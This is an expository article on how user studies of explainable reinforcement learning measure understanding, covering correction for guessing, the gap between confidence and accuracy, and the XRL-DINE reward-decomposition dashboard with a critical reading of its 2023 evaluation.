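# Correct-answer rates in user studies of explainable reinforcement learning: software engineers and chatbots compared

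## How questions are used to measure understanding of a learning agent

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the study of how to help people understand why a reinforcement learning (RL) agent acts as it does. An RL agent is a program that learns by trial and error, using numerical rewards, which action to take in each situation. Researchers have proposed many ways of explaining such agents but have tested few on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 XRL papers, of which only 16 included a user study. In one kind of user study, researchers show people an explanation, ask them questions about the agent's decisions and count the correct answers.

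### What the agent learns, and where it can go wrong

Take a controller for a home boiler. Its state is whatever it can observe, such as the hour and the indoor temperature. It has two actions, boiler on and boiler off. After each hour it receives a reward: minus 1 if the boiler burned gas, minus 5 if people were awake in a cold house. The controller has to maximise the total over time, so it needs an estimate of what each action will lead to later. That estimate is the action value, written Q(S,A): the total future reward the agent expects from taking action A in state S. Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, give the usual definition, which comes to this when written out term by term:

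$$Q(S,A) = E\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here R₀ is the reward for the action itself, and R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards for the steps after it, in which the agent follows its policy (its rule for picking actions). E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose it is five in the morning, the house is cold and everybody gets up at six. We count only the two hours until seven and set γ to 0.9. Turning the boiler on loses 1 point now and warms the house by six, so its action value is −1. Leaving it off loses nothing now and 5 points in the second hour, so its action value is 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. The agent picks the action with the higher value, so it turns the boiler on.

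Early agents kept these values in a table, which a person can read. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, by Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023), illustrates this with a textbook problem in which an agent must cross a grid without stepping off a cliff. The table shows that the agent has learned the safe route. But a table needs a finite list of states, and temperature is continuous. Modern agents therefore use a neural network to approximate the values, which spreads this knowledge over the network's weights, where nobody can see the route. Hickling and colleagues point out that even engineers who understand the network's mathematics can't tell from it how the network will reach a particular decision. An engineer can still enter a state and get back −1 and −4.5, but this doesn't show her why the two values differ.

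A developer needs the reason for an agent's action mostly for debugging. The agent learns its own behaviour, but the developer still writes the reward function, the formula that turns events into rewards. Metzger and colleagues single this function out as a source of human error because it has to balance conflicting goals. If the developer of the boiler controller types 0.5 instead of 5, leaving the boiler off is worth −0.45, which is better than the −1 for turning it on, so the family wakes up in the cold. The code works and the agent has optimised its reward correctly, but the reward function is wrong. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) lists such cases under "mismatched objectives". Its example is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment.

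Engineers can read an agent's reward function, but this gets hard once several goals interact. In the user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants chose between reward functions, and 64% liked least the condition that showed only the reward function. Engineers can also watch the agent, but the same behavior can have different causes. If a heating agent leaves a house cold at six, the cause could equally be a mistyped penalty, a faulty thermometer or too little training.

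### Real people, simplified tasks

The most convincing test of an explanation would be whether it helps a working engineer find the fault in a misbehaving system. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this application-grounded evaluation, and it takes a lot of time and effort. Functionally-grounded evaluation takes the least effort because it involves no people. A researcher computes a score for the explanation, such as how few features it uses. Human-grounded evaluation lies in between, and they describe it as "real humans, simplified tasks". Participants might see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, or work out what would have to change for the output to be different. This approach allowed Metzger and colleagues to test XRL-DINE, their visual dashboard for explaining an agent's decisions, with software engineers who were not experts in reinforcement learning.

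A simplified task can miss differences between explanations that appear in a realistic one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested the same two explanation styles on both kinds of task. Both tasks used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content passed some threshold. In the simplified task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, and they were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed recognised ingredients. In the realistic task, a different group judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's advice at hand. When that advice was wrong, people who saw similar meals answered correctly 63% of the time, against 48% for people who saw ingredient lists.

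### Correct answers, speed and the luck of guessing

Metzger and colleagues recorded whether each answer was correct, how long it took, and what participants thought of the dashboard. Effectiveness, their term for the correct-answer rate, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions asked. Efficiency, their measure of speed, is the number of correct answers divided by the minutes spent. Someone who gets six of eight questions right in nine minutes has an effectiveness of 75% and an efficiency of 0.67 correct answers per minute.

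Efficiency, the number of correct answers per minute, is a poor measure of understanding on its own. A person who clicks at random through four-option questions, one every ten seconds, averages 1.5 correct answers a minute, a much higher rate than a careful participant's. Answering time doesn't help much either. Towers and colleagues detected no difference between the time people spent on right and wrong answers for three of the four explanation formats they tested.

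Correct-answer rates also need to be compared with chance, the rate that random guessing would produce. Chance is one divided by the number of options, averaged over the questions. It was 25% for Towers and colleagues, who offered four options, and 50% in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where participants chose between two. Metzger and colleagues put the rate at 21% in their study, about what a mix of four- and five-option questions would give. A score of 55% is therefore well above chance when questions have four options, but only slightly above it when they have two.

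To compare such scores, a researcher can apply the correction for guessing:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{rate} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

The formula is based on a crude model in which the test-taker knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Her rate is then K + (1 − K) × chance, and solving for K gives the correction. Suppose she answers ten four-option questions and gets seven right. The corrected rate is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60, which corresponds to knowing six answers and guessing one of the other four correctly. Examiners get the same result by deducting 1/(*n* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, where *n* is the number of options, as *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods* describes. Here that is 7 − 3 × ⅓ = 6. On a four-option test, a raw 25% becomes 0 and 100% stays at 100%. *Cognitive empathy across the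 lifespan*, which applies the formula to an empathy test, notes that anything below 25% turns negative.

According to the review *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, the main criticism of corrections for guessing is that people rarely either know the answer or guess blindly. Somebody who can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and the formula treats some of those correct guesses as full knowledge. People also favour some answers over others. With one of the formats that Towers and colleagues tested, participants chose "survive" as the agent's goal 144 times in 400, though it was the right answer only 100 times. This preference probably partly explains their 46.5% accuracy on that goal.

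A control group, which answers the same questions without the explanation, deals with this better than any formula because it shows what people manage from common sense and habit. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend one for every study. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, asked eight experienced players of strategy games to predict what would happen a few steps later in a game. The players got eight of eight answers right with diagrams of cause and effect, and four of eight in a control condition where they could instead scroll back through the game and see numerical importance scores. This is very little data, and Zhang and colleagues present it only as suggestive.

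### Why opinions are a separate measurement

Asking people whether they understood an agent is much easier than testing them. Towers and colleagues did both. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with one of four goals (eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible). They then showed 100 people explanations of single decisions and asked them which goal the agent had and how well each explanation format had helped them understand. The table shows their results with the correction for guessing added.

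| Explanation format | Correct answers | Corrected for guessing | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 37% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of upcoming rewards, in words and a chart | 34.9% | 13% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 5% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of influential parts of the screen | 22.5% | −3% | 3.23 |

People who read a description of the next action rated their understanding about as highly as people who watched the video, but they did barely better than guessing. On the 48 answers where they said they were very confident, they were right 20.8% of the time. The format with the second-best score got the worst rating.

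Other studies have found the same gap. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that when 28 people predicted a language model's answers, explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In Buçinca and colleagues' realistic task, 63% of participants preferred the AI that listed ingredients, even though participants caught fewer of its errors.

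Users' opinions are still useful. An engineer who dislikes a tool won't open it, and Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to keep asking for them, partly because a mismatch between confidence and accuracy is a warning sign. Metzger and colleagues measured perceived usefulness and ease of use with a standard questionnaire, the Technology Acceptance Model, and reported the results separately from the task scores. That separation seems right, because a usefulness rating predicts whether people will want the dashboard but can't replace a count of their correct answers.

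### Where the answer key comes from

To count correct answers, researchers must know what they are, and for questions about an agent, that depends on what the agent computed. Common sense about the task can mislead. For example, a householder asked why the mistyped boiler controller left the heating off at five may say that nobody was up yet. That would be a reasonable explanation if a person had made the decision, but this agent was weighing 1 point for gas against 0.45 points for cold. Researchers need the agent's action values to know that the householder's answer is wrong.

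Correct answers are harder to establish for some questions than for others. For "what will the agent do next?", the researcher runs the agent in that state and records the action. For "what is its goal?", Towers and colleagues used the reward function from training. This gives a clear answer, although their agents sometimes played so badly that their behaviour fitted the goal poorly. Questions about intermediate goals are harder because Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for finding an agent's true sub-goal. Researchers may have to label the states by hand, so the correct answers depend on their judgement. Researchers can also ask which smallest change to the situation would have altered the decision, but checking the answer takes heavy computation.

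An answer key taken from the agent also reveals bad explanations. An explanation can lack fidelity, meaning that it does not accurately reflect what the agent computed, and a reader who follows it will then give wrong answers. A chatbot's explanations may also lack stability, meaning that they change when somebody asks again. Baer and colleagues measured the effect of low fidelity without using a real AI. They generated curves with a local peak for class A and a local valley for class B, and highlighted the stretch of curve that supposedly drove the decision. For some of their 200 participants, they moved the highlight partly off target. People predicted the class correctly 69.0% of the time when the highlight was fully on target, but only 54.4% of the time when the overlap was 70%, which is barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

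### Reading, explaining and predicting

Even with a perfect answer key, correct answers can reflect quite different abilities. Suppose a screen displays the boiler controller's action values at five in the morning. Anyone who can read a bar chart can answer "Which action has the higher value?" from the display. To answer "Why did the agent turn the boiler on?", participants have to explain that the later penalty for a cold house outweighed the cost of the gas. To answer "What would it do if everybody slept until nine?", they have to predict the agent's behavior in a case that the display doesn't cover.

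The question "What will the agent do next?" tests whether users can predict the agent's behaviour. If the explanation names the next action, however, users only have to read the answer. Gyevnar and Towers see this problem with counterfactual explanations ("had the situation been different in this way, the agent would have done that"), which commonly contain the answer to any question about what would change the decision. They also warn that a next action can be easy to guess and reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds of steps towards a goal.

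A participant can also do well at predicting an agent's choices but badly at explaining them, or the reverse. Baer and colleagues asked participants to make 20 test predictions and then describe the pattern that the AI used. Among the 51 people who saw fully accurate highlights, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule; 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Of the 17 people who named the rule when the highlight was 85% on target, 9 scored below 16. Some of the good predictors may have lacked words for a shape in an abstract curve, and a single written question can't distinguish them from people who hadn't grasped the rule.

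## The XRL-DINE dashboard and its web-server example

XRL-DINE is a dashboard for engineers who build self-adaptive systems, which are programs that reconfigure themselves while they run. For example, an online shop might rent extra servers when traffic rises. Its developers can't foresee every traffic pattern and often don't know how much a given change will help, so they may leave these decisions to an RL agent that keeps learning on the live system. The agent's reward function has to balance fast pages against income and server bills. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) introduced XRL-DINE to show how an agent trades off such goals, so that developers who dislike the balance can change the reward function. The dashboard combines two older techniques, reward decomposition and interestingness elements.

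### Splitting the reward by goal

Most RL agents receive a single number after each action, with all the goals mixed together. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), kept the parts separate. Each part is a reward channel, and the agent learns a separate action value for each channel *c*. The ordinary action value is their sum:

$$Q(S,A) = \sum_c Q_c(S,A)$$

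The agent still picks the action with the highest total, but an engineer can now see what makes up each total. For the boiler controller at five in the morning, the −1 for turning the boiler on comes entirely from gas use, and the −4.5 for leaving it off comes entirely from the cold.

This only works if the developer trains the channels together. An older method, HRA, computes each channel's values as if that channel alone would decide every later action. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world with gold and treasure. The HRA agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points and kept walking into a wall until the episode ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, while waiting had a higher total because it counted both the gold and the treasure that the agent could still fetch.

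Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend updating every channel towards the action with the highest total. They proved that each channel's values then converge to the correct ones for agents that keep their values in a table. XRL-DINE uses the same update rule with neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. Under this rule, the revenue value of adding a server is the revenue the agent can expect if it adds one now and then goes back to balancing revenue against its other goals. An agent trained on revenue alone might expect more and might choose differently.

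Decomposing an agent's reward can expose problems that nobody would notice by watching the agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, and it landed safely. The reward channels showed that the penalty for crashing hardly mattered near the landing pad, where one would expect it to matter most. Nearly every decision was governed by rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad, which were shaping rewards that designers add to speed up learning.

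However, decomposition produces a breakdown for every decision without showing which ones deserve attention. Feit and colleagues ran their system for 62,000 time steps, which would produce too many bar charts for an engineer to read.

### Finding the moments worth explaining

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, worked on this selection problem. Their software searches an agent's history for situations that are unusually common or rare, or in which the agent has tried many different actions. It also finds local highs and lows, where the agent values its current state above or below every state it can reach next. They showed people short video clips of these moments from agents playing the arcade game Frogger. Clips of only the good moments, or only the bad ones, could give viewers wrong expectations of an agent.

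Sequeira and Gervasio say that the selected moments are not themselves explanations. From a local high, a viewer can tell that the agent expects things to get worse, but not for which of its goals. XRL-DINE therefore uses interestingness elements to choose the time steps and uses reward channels to break them down. Feit and colleagues call the result "decomposed interestingness elements", which gives DINE its name.

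### The simulated web application

Feit and colleagues tried the dashboard on SWIM, a simulated web application. Experiments on real web servers are slow and expensive, and traffic never repeats exactly, which makes it hard to compare two controllers. Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan report in *SWIM* that their simulation can process 18 hours of traffic (29 million requests on 60 servers) in five minutes on a laptop.

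The agent observes such things as the request rate and the response time. It can add a server, remove one, raise or lower the "dimmer", or do nothing, which the dashboard labels "No Adaptation". The dimmer sets the share of requests that get optional content, such as product recommendations. This content affects revenue but takes a lot of computing power. After each step the agent receives this reward:

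$$R_{\text{total}} = 4\,R_{\text{satisfaction}} + 2\,R_{\text{revenue}} + 1\,R_{\text{costs}}$$

User satisfaction depends on the average latency *x*, the delay before a user gets a response. It is 0.5 for any latency up to 0.02, falls in a straight line to −0.5 at a latency of 1, and declines more slowly after that. Revenue multiplies the number of requests in the time step by the average income per request:

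$$R_{\text{revenue}} = \tau a \left[R_M + d\,(R_O - R_M)\right]$$

Here τ is the length of the step, *a* is the rate at which requests arrive, and *d* is the dimmer. R_O is the income from a request with optional content, and R_M is the income from a request without it. With the dimmer at 0.1, one request in ten earns R_O. The costs channel is the negative of the server bill, so it falls by the same amount for each extra server. Every action except No Adaptation also carries a penalty of 0.1, which discourages the agent from adapting constantly.

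Feit and colleagues found the weights 4, 2 and 1 by experiment. They didn't want one channel to determine every decision, because the dashboard would then have few trade-offs to show.

### One decision worked by hand

Suppose the agent is choosing between three of its actions. The action values in the table are invented and already include the weights. The number in brackets is each value minus the worst value in its channel, which is 4 for satisfaction, 1 for revenue and 0.5 for costs.

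| Action | User satisfaction | Revenue | Running costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 (4) | 2 (1) | 1.5 (1) | 11.5 (6) |
| Add server | 7 (3) | 3 (2) | 0.5 (0) | 10.5 (5) |
| Remove server | 4 (0) | 1 (0) | 2 (1.5) | 7 (1.5) |

"No change" has the highest value, 11.5, although it is the best action for only one of the three channels. The revenue channel is highest if the agent adds a server (3 against 2), and the costs channel is highest if it removes one (2 against 1.5).

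The dashboard's "Reward Channel Dominance" chart shows such values as stacked columns, with one column per action and one colour per channel. The absolute version shows the unadjusted values, and the relative version shows the numbers in brackets. Subtracting the worst values takes 5.5 off every total, so the ranking and the gaps between actions stay the same. The relative version is easier to read because real action values can be negative (the costs channel always is, since servers only cost money) and can differ enormously between channels. In the decision that Feit and colleagues examine most closely, the axis runs from −20 to 40 in the absolute chart and from 0 to 3 in the relative chart. But the relative chart can't show whether the agent's expected revenue is good or bad whichever action it takes, so the dashboard offers both versions.

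The relative chart is also easy to misread. Satisfaction makes up 4 of the 6 points in the winning column, but it is decisive only against removing a server. Compared with adding one, "no change" gains 1 point on satisfaction and loses 1 on revenue, so it wins by the 1 point it gains on running costs. The bars measure each action's distance from the worst one, so an engineer who wants to know why the agent didn't add a server has to compare two columns colour by colour.

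Juozapaitis and colleagues make this comparison directly with a "reward difference explanation", which subtracts one action's channel values from the other's and gives +1, −1 and +1 here. When there are many channels, they shorten the list to a "minimal sufficient explanation", whose core is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. To explain choosing "no change" over adding a server, that set must include both satisfaction and costs. For "no change" over removing a server, satisfaction alone is enough, because its advantage of 4 points outweighs the disadvantage of 0.5. Feit and colleagues suggest adding such explanations to XRL-DINE for systems with more actions and channels.

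### Flagging the overruled channels

The dashboard also marks decisions in which a channel strongly favours some other action than the one taken. Feit and colleagues adapted this from the way Sequeira and Gervasio measure an agent's certainty, which uses the evenness of its past choices:

$$\text{evenness} = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln N}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of times the agent chose action *i* in a given state, and *N* is the number of actions. Evenness is 1 if the agent chose every action equally often and 0 if it always chose the same one. An agent that has finished learning and always takes the highest-valued action has an evenness of 0 in every state, even where the second-best action is almost as good. Feit and colleagues therefore apply the formula to each channel's normalised action values. The dashboard flags a decision if at least one channel has sufficiently unequal values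 and that channel's best action is not the one the agent took.

The threshold for "sufficiently unequal", ρ, is 0.3 by default. If inequality is taken as 1 minus evenness and the bracketed values in the worked decision are converted to shares, revenue's 1, 2 and 0 become ⅓, ⅔ and 0, which gives an inequality of 0.42. The figure for running costs is 0.39. Both exceed 0.3, so the dashboard would show two alternatives to "no change": "add server" in the colour for revenue and "remove server" in the colour for costs. With ρ at 0.4, only the revenue alternative would remain, and at 0.5 neither would. Satisfaction produces no alternative at any ρ because its best action is the one the agent took.

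These figures depend heavily on the normalisation. If we turn the raw revenue values 2, 3 and 1 into shares, the inequality is only 0.08 and the flag disappears. A threshold of 0.3 therefore means little by itself, and an engineer has to tune it by looking at how many decisions the dashboard flags. In the 62,000 time steps that Feit and colleagues measured, changing ρ moved the share of flagged decisions from close to zero to 100%.

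The 2022 paper calls this display "Important Interaction". Metzger and colleagues renamed it "Uncertain Action" a year later, which seems a worse name because most readers would take it to mean a near tie. The dashboard flags a decision when a channel's values clearly favour one action and the agent takes another, which can happen even when the chosen action's total is far ahead. It doesn't flag two actions that are almost level if every channel has the same favourite.

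Metzger and colleagues also added a sentence for each flagged decision, which follows a fixed template and is written as if the agent were speaking. For the worked decision, it would say that adding a server would help revenue, but that leaving the system alone is more important at the moment for user satisfaction. The template has room for only the dominant winning goal, so the sentence would leave out running costs, which tipped the decision.

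### Marking highs and lows

A third display, "Reward Channel Extremum", marks local highs and lows on each channel's reward curve. The value of a state for a channel is the highest action value the channel has there. In the worked decision, this is 3 for revenue. The dashboard compares it with the value of every state the agent could reach in one step. If those states are worth 2.85, 2.8 and 2.7 for revenue, the current state is a local high by a margin of 0.15. The dashboard would mark this high because the margin exceeds the threshold φ, which is 0.1 by default. Raising φ to 0.2 would hide it and leave only larger peaks and dips.

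To make this comparison, the dashboard has to predict what each action would lead to. The agent has only action values and no model for predicting this, so Feit and colleagues trained a separate neural network on the agent's stored experience to predict the next state from the current state and an action. The highs and lows are therefore only as good as this network's predictions. The dominance bars don't depend on the network because they come straight from the agent's action values.

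The dashboard shows all of this on one timeline. Curves of the system's state are at the top, followed by the reward curves with their highs and lows marked, the agent's actions and the flagged alternatives. Clicking on a time step opens its dominance bars.

### Time step T+13

Feit and colleagues describe part of the timeline, starting at step 22,575, after the agent's learning had settled. Metzger and colleagues, who reuse the example, number this step T+1. At this step, the application has ten servers and a dimmer of 0.1. Requests increase between T+4 and T+6 and then stay near the higher level. The agent has already started removing servers and is down to eight by T+5. It also lowers the dimmer, which reaches zero by T+7, so that no request gets optional content. It then takes no action through T+13. During most of this time, the dashboard shows "Add Server" as the alternative for revenue,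 and in the second half it regularly shows "Remove Server" for running costs.

The bars for T+13 have the same pattern as the worked decision. No Adaptation ranks first, Add Server is close behind, and Remove Server has less than half the winner's relative total. User satisfaction contributes most to the winning column, but Feit and colleagues point out that it would not have been enough to beat Add Server without the small contribution from running costs. They also read the tall satisfaction bar as a sign of "strongly biased action selection". That reading is too strong, because the bar is relative and its height partly reflects how bad the worst action would be for users. The agent adds a server after T+13.

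This shows a developer that the agent handled the extra traffic by cutting optional content, giving up revenue to keep pages fast and the server bill low. If the business doesn't want that trade-off, she can change the reward function, using the bars to estimate by how much. In the worked decision, revenue's weight would have to more than double, from 2 to above 4, for "add server" to score highest. This estimate is rough because an agent retrained with the new weight would also behave differently later on, which would change all the values.

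### What the dashboard leaves out

XRL-DINE needs action values, and many modern agents don't have them. In policy-based reinforcement learning, the neural network directly outputs the probability of each action, so there are no values to split into channels. Counterfactuals, similar situations in which the agent would have acted differently, can explain such an agent instead. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents a software library that generates them for any agent, and demonstrates it on a policy-based one that moves rental bikes between five stations. Three of the library's four methods search the simulated environment and took 35 to 191 seconds per explanation on average. The fourth needed hours of training and then produced each explanation in under a millisecond, but 18% of its counterfactuals broke basic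 rules of the task, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. Counterfactuals also don't show how the agent weighed its goals, which is the main thing XRL-DINE provides.

The developer must also be able to split the reward, before training starts, into parts that make sense separately. Feit and colleagues warn that if two channels depend on each other, it becomes hard to understand what either one means. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model does part of the splitting by identifying the components in the reward code and rewriting the code to return each one separately.

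A more basic limit is that the bars show each reward channel's contribution to the agent's decision but not which aspects of the environment's state produced it. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to reward decomposition in general. At T+13 an engineer can see that the revenue channel favours another server, but not whether this is because of the request rate, the dimmer or some accidental pattern in the training data. Feit and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are not causal. They also note that an engineer can't ask the dashboard a follow-up question, a gap that the group's later chatbot, Chat4XAI, addresses.

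Delays make the causes even harder to guess. A new server has to boot before it speeds anything up, whereas lowering the dimmer helps at once. The agent may therefore choose the dimmer only because its reward arrives sooner. The bars can't show this difference because they add up rewards from all future steps. *TalkToAgent* splits action values by time as well as by component, which would let an engineer see when each expected reward would arrive.

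## Software engineers tested on the dashboard, 2023 and 2024

Metzger and colleagues first tested XRL-DINE on people in early 2023. They gave 54 participants the dashboard and eight questions about the web-server agent, and 76% of the answers were correct. The study had no control group, so it is unknown how many questions participants would have answered correctly without the dashboard. The 2024 journal version has 73 participants and a control group.

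### Who took part

The 2023 study was an online questionnaire that ran for 30 days from 26 January. Jan Laufer, the preprint's second author, contacted all the participants by e-mail or in person. The analysis covers the 54 people who completed the questionnaire and excludes the 23 who stopped partway.

Metzger and colleagues describe the participants as software engineers from academia and industry, but 82% came from academia and 11% from industry. The reported percentages correspond to 20 researchers, 15 master's students, 9 bachelor's students, 6 people in industry and 4 who didn't give a job. More than half were in their twenties.

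The defence of this choice is that the study was a human-grounded evaluation, so participants didn't have to be experts in reinforcement learning or cloud computing. That seems fair for the task scores, since a master's student can learn to read a stacked column chart about as well as a professional. The scores also didn't differ significantly by degree or job, although with only six people from industry, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

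Recruiting through personal contact probably affected participants' opinions more than their scores. People who know Laufer may rate his group's dashboard more favorably, but their goodwill wouldn't help them answer questions correctly.

### What participants saw

Before the study, five researchers worked through a draft of the questionnaire while thinking aloud, and Metzger and colleagues reworded ambiguous tasks. In the final version, they asked participants to imagine being software engineers trying to understand an agent's decisions. They then described the simulated web application, the goals the agent had to balance, and the available actions with examples of their typical effects. Participants could reread this text at any time.

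Participants then took comprehension checks, with multiple-choice questions about topics such as the agent's goals, its actions and what each part of the dashboard shows.

For the tasks, participants used the interactive dashboard with 21 time steps loaded, including T+13. They couldn't change its two thresholds from their defaults, so everyone saw the same display.

This makes the participants' scores comparable but removes a difficult part of an engineer's job. The agent had already made more than 22,000 decisions, and the researchers chose which 21 to show. The study therefore doesn't test whether XRL-DINE's interestingness elements would lead an engineer to the right ones.

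Participants also never saw the reward function. They could have identified the most important goal from its weights without using the dashboard, and Metzger and colleagues wanted to know whether the dashboard was enough by itself. A developer debugging an agent would normally have the reward function, because she or a colleague wrote it. She would want to know how much the dashboard adds to the code, which this study didn't measure.

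All the results concern one agent running one simulated application, a limit that Metzger and colleagues acknowledge. The technique isn't limited to web servers. Jan Laufer's staff page at Universität Duisburg-Essen lists a 2023 bachelor's thesis he supervised on applying XRL-DINE to an adaptive video encoder.

### Eight tasks on three topics

Each task was a single-choice question, with the options in random order. The survey software timed participants from when they started reading a task until they submitted their answer.

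In tasks on the first topic, participants answered questions about why the web application was in a particular state. They had to distinguish the agent's actions from its adaptations. Every decision, including No Adaptation, counts as an action, but only a decision that changes the system counts as an adaptation. Between T+7 and T+13, for instance, the agent kept choosing No Adaptation, so it took an action at every step but made no adaptations.

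The second topic was why the agent had made a particular decision, how certain it had been and what it might have done instead. A participant who took the dashboard's label "Uncertain Action" to mean a near tie could read the bars correctly and still choose the wrong answer.

For the third topic, participants had to identify the agent's overall goal, the sub-goal behind a decision and the sub-goals that the alternatives would have served.

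The table below sorts the eight tasks into these topics in the only way that reproduces the average scores Metzger and colleagues give for each topic.

| Task | Topic | Correct answers (of 54) | Correct-answer rate | Average time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State of the system | 35 | 65% | 2:00 |
| 2 | Decision and alternatives | 49 | 91% | 0:56 |
| 3 | State of the system | 51 | 94% | 0:47 |
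| 4 | Decision and alternatives | 33 | 61% | 1:59 |
| 5 | Decision and alternatives | 34 | 63% | 1:30 |
| 6 | Goals | 43 | 80% | 1:05 |
| 7 | Goals | 37 | 69% | 0:46 |
| 8 | Goals | 45 | 83% | 1:16 |
| Mean | | 40.9 | 76% | 1:17 |

All three topics concern decisions shown on the screen. Participants didn't have to predict what the agent would do in a new situation or find a planted fault, so the 76% measures how well they could read and interpret the dashboard. Debugging requires this skill, but an engineer who has it may still not know what to change in the reward function.

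### Which tasks were hard

Participants averaged 80% on tasks about the state of the system, 77% on goals, and 72% on decisions and their alternatives. Metzger and colleagues conclude that participants did about equally well on all three topics. The averages are close, but each combines easy and hard tasks. Scores on the two tasks about the state of the system differ by 30 percentage points, as do scores on the easiest and hardest tasks about decisions.

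Tasks 4 and 5, both about a decision and its alternatives, were the hardest, and participants spent a long time on them. Metzger and colleagues suggest that working out why an agent chose one action over another may be harder than identifying its goals. The relative dominance chart could add to the difficulty, because it makes the best two actions awkward to compare. But task 2 was on the same topic, and 91% got it right, so the topic can't be the whole explanation.

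Task 1 took two minutes on average, longer than any other task, and a third of participants got it wrong. If they did the tasks in numerical order, this was the first time they had to find something on the dashboard, so some of the difficulty was probably lack of practice. Participants answered Task 7 faster than any other task, yet 17 of the 54 got it wrong. One of the wrong options may have looked so obviously right that they didn't check it.

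### What an average of 76% means

Random guessing would have produced 21% correct answers. Correcting for guessing gives a rate of (0.76 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.70. If we crudely assume that participants either knew an answer or guessed at random, the average participant knew the answers to 5.6 of the eight tasks. The corrected rate for task 4, the hardest, is about one half.

Few participants scored near the average, however. A third of them, 18 people, solved all eight tasks, and one person solved none. If everyone had had the same chance of solving a given task, multiplying the eight rates in the table gives an estimate of about 10%, or five people, solving all eight. The actual number was more than three times that, so the mistakes were concentrated among the other 36 participants, who averaged about five correct answers out of eight. The dashboard seems to have been clear to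 a sizeable minority and only partly clear to the rest.

Of the 54 participants, 22 (41%) passed all the comprehension checks. They answered 82% of the tasks correctly, or 0.77 after the correction for guessing. The remaining 32 must have averaged about 71%, so people who missed something in the instructions could still do most of the tasks, perhaps because the text stayed available.

Including those 32 in the main result was a good decision. The 22 who passed may have read more carefully or been better at this kind of puzzle, so their 82% would be too high an estimate for engineers in general. Since 59% of the engineers missed at least one check, the instructions or the checks may also be at fault. Towers and colleagues did exclude people in their Ms. Pac-Man study, but their standard was much looser, excluding only participants who answered neither of two introductory questions correctly.

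### A minute and a half per correct answer

Metzger and colleagues report an average efficiency of 0.67 correct tasks per minute, which means participants needed about 1.5 minutes (1 / 0.67) for each correct task. They mistakenly conclude that participants needed a little over two thirds of a minute.

The fastest participant's result confirms that the average was not 40 seconds per task. That person solved all eight tasks in under five minutes, with an efficiency of 1.7 tasks per minute, or about 35 seconds per task. If the average had been 40 seconds, the fastest of 54 people would have been only about five seconds per task quicker than average.

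The average times in the table add up to 10 minutes and 19 seconds, in which the average participant solved 6.06 tasks. That is 1.7 minutes per correct answer, which is slower still. The two figures probably differ because 0.67 is an average of the participants' individual efficiencies, which gives fast people more influence. For example, if one person solves eight tasks in five minutes and another solves four in ten, their efficiencies are 1.6 and 0.4 tasks per minute, with an average of 1.0. But together they solve 12 tasks in 15 minutes, which is only 0.8 per minute.

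The mistake also appears in the preprint's conclusion, so readers who look only there will think that people used the dashboard more than twice as fast as they did. The mistake doesn't affect the correct-answer rates. A minute and a half may well be acceptable for understanding a decision, but it can't be compared with the time another tool would take, because nobody solved the same tasks with one.

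### Useful, but hard for some to learn

After the tasks, participants rated statements about the dashboard on a five-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". For usefulness, 64% of the ratings were positive and 15% negative; for ease of use, 53% were positive and 28% negative. Metzger and colleagues listed the negative options first because people tend to pick the first option that roughly fits their view. If anything, this order should have lowered the ratings.

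The statement that the dashboard would make the participant's job easier was the most popular, with 72% positive ratings. This is hard to interpret because nearly half of the participants were students and few of the rest worked in industry. Many of them were probably imagining a job that would require them to explain an agent's decisions.

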